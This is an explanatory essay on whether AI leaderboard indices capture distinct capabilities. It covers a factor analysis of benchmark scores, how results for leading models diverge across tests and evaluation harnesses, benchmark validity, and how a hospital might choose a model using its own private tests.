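The leaderboard's data can be used to test how much a single score leaves out. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a copy of the data from 6 July 2026, when the index still used an older set of tests. The copy included 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results come from the only 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

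Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they resembled paid work. In GDPval, models produce professional documents, which are ranked in pairs. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model uses software tools to help a simulated customer. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything a general score doesn't.

The 12 benchmarks had a lot in common. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, well above the 50% threshold Zhu had set before the analysis.

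Release date also explained about half of the variance in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the linear effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points, just under the preset threshold of 15.

We can conclude very little from the near miss. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the threshold. Zhu had planned to use one row per model instead of one per configuration, and under that rule the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu also discloses that the threshold came from misreading Kearns's results on model size. Newer models in these data do score higher on the general factor, but we can't tell from the data how much of the factor's dominance is due to release date.

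After the adjustment for date, parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the economic benchmarks did load together on one of them. But a test of factual knowledge loaded on that factor at 0.69, more strongly than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50), so calling it an economic factor is hard to justify.

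Zhu's last test was about prediction. For each economic benchmark in turn, Zhu set aside a fifth of the configurations and used the others to learn how scores on that benchmark depend on the remaining 11. The resulting rule then had to predict the scores of the configurations left out, and Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction. These are the best results for three sets of information:

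| Prediction based on | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |

Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

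The gain depended on the prediction method. The figures for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which repeatedly split the models into groups by cutoffs. With these tree-based methods, the average beat the three factors on all four benchmarks, and by a wider margin (0.23 and 0.18 in mean squared error). Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted best. That is reasonable, since 96 rows are few for tree-based methods, but the plan hadn't specified which method would determine the result.

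Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048), so even the linear result isn't specific to economic work. Zhu concludes that leaderboards should report separate benchmark scores as well as an index, and that anyone who claims a benchmark measures something distinct should state which kind of test supports the claim.

The 77% figure is probably too high for a task unlike anything in the battery. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the predictors still included the other three. For Terminal-Bench v2.1, they also included a harder set of command-line tasks from the same family. Zhu notes that leaving out all the economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

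A typical error of 0.47 standard deviations sounds small, but it matters when two models are close. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the model with the higher predicted score will actually do better this often:

| Gap between the two predictions, in standard deviations | Chance that the higher prediction identifies the better model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
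| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 99.9% |

Using three factors raises the chance at a gap of 0.5 only from 77% to 79%. A single score is therefore enough for a buyer who wants to rule out weak models. A buyer choosing between the top two will learn more by testing them than by using a more complex index.

### How the leading models differ

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index with 167, 17 points above GPT-5. But on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 65%, according to MindStudio, a software vendor. MindStudio also reports that Astra lost ground on other benchmarks, including GDPval and a test of banking tasks.

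Newer figures diverge in the same way. Anthropic's later launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists four scores for Humanity's Last Exam with tools, from 57.2% to 74.2%. The model with the lowest exam score got 71.0% at reading charts, while a rival with 65.6% on the exam got only 44.8% on charts. Someone who needs answers to expert questions would therefore rank these two models in the opposite order from someone who needs figures read off charts.

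The ranking can even depend on how an evaluator scores a single set of tasks. The same page gives two kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, the long business projects in Artificial Analysis's index. One model passed 66.1% of the checks and was rated 1785 overall, while another passed 61.2% and was rated 1800. The overall rating combines the checks with judgements of how good the analysis is and how professional the result looks. A firm that plans to rewrite the model's work anyway might care only about the checks.

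A model's score also depends on the software around it. In ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's test, a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the higher score in its summary.

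Both results can be correct. The standard software gives a fairer comparison with other companies' models because they all work under the same conditions. The higher score may be a better guide for a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features. Any single score for Astra would suit one of these uses better than the other.

### Whether the benchmarks are valid

An index can be no better than the tests behind it. Zhu cites Bean and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They found that 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

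A benchmark without such evidence could still be valid, and those counted as having "any evidence" may have very little. But the finding makes it risky to assume that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. A model might do well on a test of "medical reasoning" because it has memorized textbooks, and a buyer couldn't tell this from the score.

Combining many benchmarks into one score partly cancels out their unrelated flaws, but not flaws they share, such as using tasks that are easier to mark than real work. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models train more aggressively for common benchmarks, which would make the capability gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

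### Using a score to choose a model

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes should begin by defining its decision more specifically than "Which model is most intelligent?" It needs to know which of the models it can afford, and can lawfully give patients' data to, will omit or invent the fewest facts that affect treatment. An overall index would give it only part of the answer.

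An index may be enough for other decisions. A journalist who asks whether the best models have improved since 2024 can use Epoch AI's index, because Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, far more than the uncertainty in a typical score. It is harder to tell whether progress has recently sped up. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

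Next, the hospital should check whether the battery contains tasks like its own. Artificial Analysis's main index includes questions about long documents, but they count for only 5% of the total. The index is also mostly in English, so it would be a poor guide to how well a model handles notes in Portuguese. The hospital should also look at how the evaluator awards points. In the office-automation test, for instance, a model that breaks one of the rules gets no credit for the task, however much of it is done. That may suit a hospital better than partial credit.

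If the index has relevant benchmarks, the hospital can look for shortfalls by comparing each model's actual scores on them with its expected scores. Chance affects scores more on small benchmarks. If the expected score is 73%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 7 points on a test with 40 independent questions and by about 10 points on one with 20. A shortfall of 18 points is therefore probably real on the longer test but less certain on the shorter one. Anyone who checks 40 benchmarks should also expect chance alone to produce about one shortfall at least twice as large as the typical error.

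The hospital should then compare models released at about the same time because, as Zhu points out, a ranking of models released months apart is largely a ranking by date. The single number explained 77% of the variance overall in Zhu's test. If release date accounted for half of that, the number would explain about 63% of the variance among models released together.

Small leads in a general capability score deserve little weight. Epoch gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. Gemini is probably ahead, but a few months of progress would erase its lead. These intervals also cover only the uncertainty in the general score, so a model with a precisely estimated score could still be unexpectedly bad at a particular task, such as summarising notes.

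The best evidence will come from the hospital's own tasks. The hospital could take 200 notes that no developer has seen, have two models summarise each one, and ask doctors to mark the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. The notes need to stay private because a published test can end up in a model's training data. Artificial Analysis has increased its use of private tasks for a similar reason, and benchmarks with private tasks or answers made up 45% of the index in version 4.3.

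Suppose model A leaves out something important in 10 summaries and model B in 20, and they never both do so for the same note. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. With 400 notes and the same error rates, that would fall to a little more than one time in a hundred. The hospital should also test each model with the software and settings its doctors will use, given how much these changed Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3.

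Finally, it should report a profile if the models have different strengths. The doctors might find these errors in the 200 summaries:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Important fact left out | 10 | 20 |
| Fact invented | 8 | 2 |
| Total errors | 18 | 22 |

A made fewer errors in total, but the hospital might prefer B if its doctors always check the original notes for anything missing and are more likely to be misled by an invented diagnosis. If the notes are too long to check, it might prefer A. The hospital needs both rows of the table to choose. If one model had made fewer errors of both kinds and cost no more to run, the hospital could have used the total alone.
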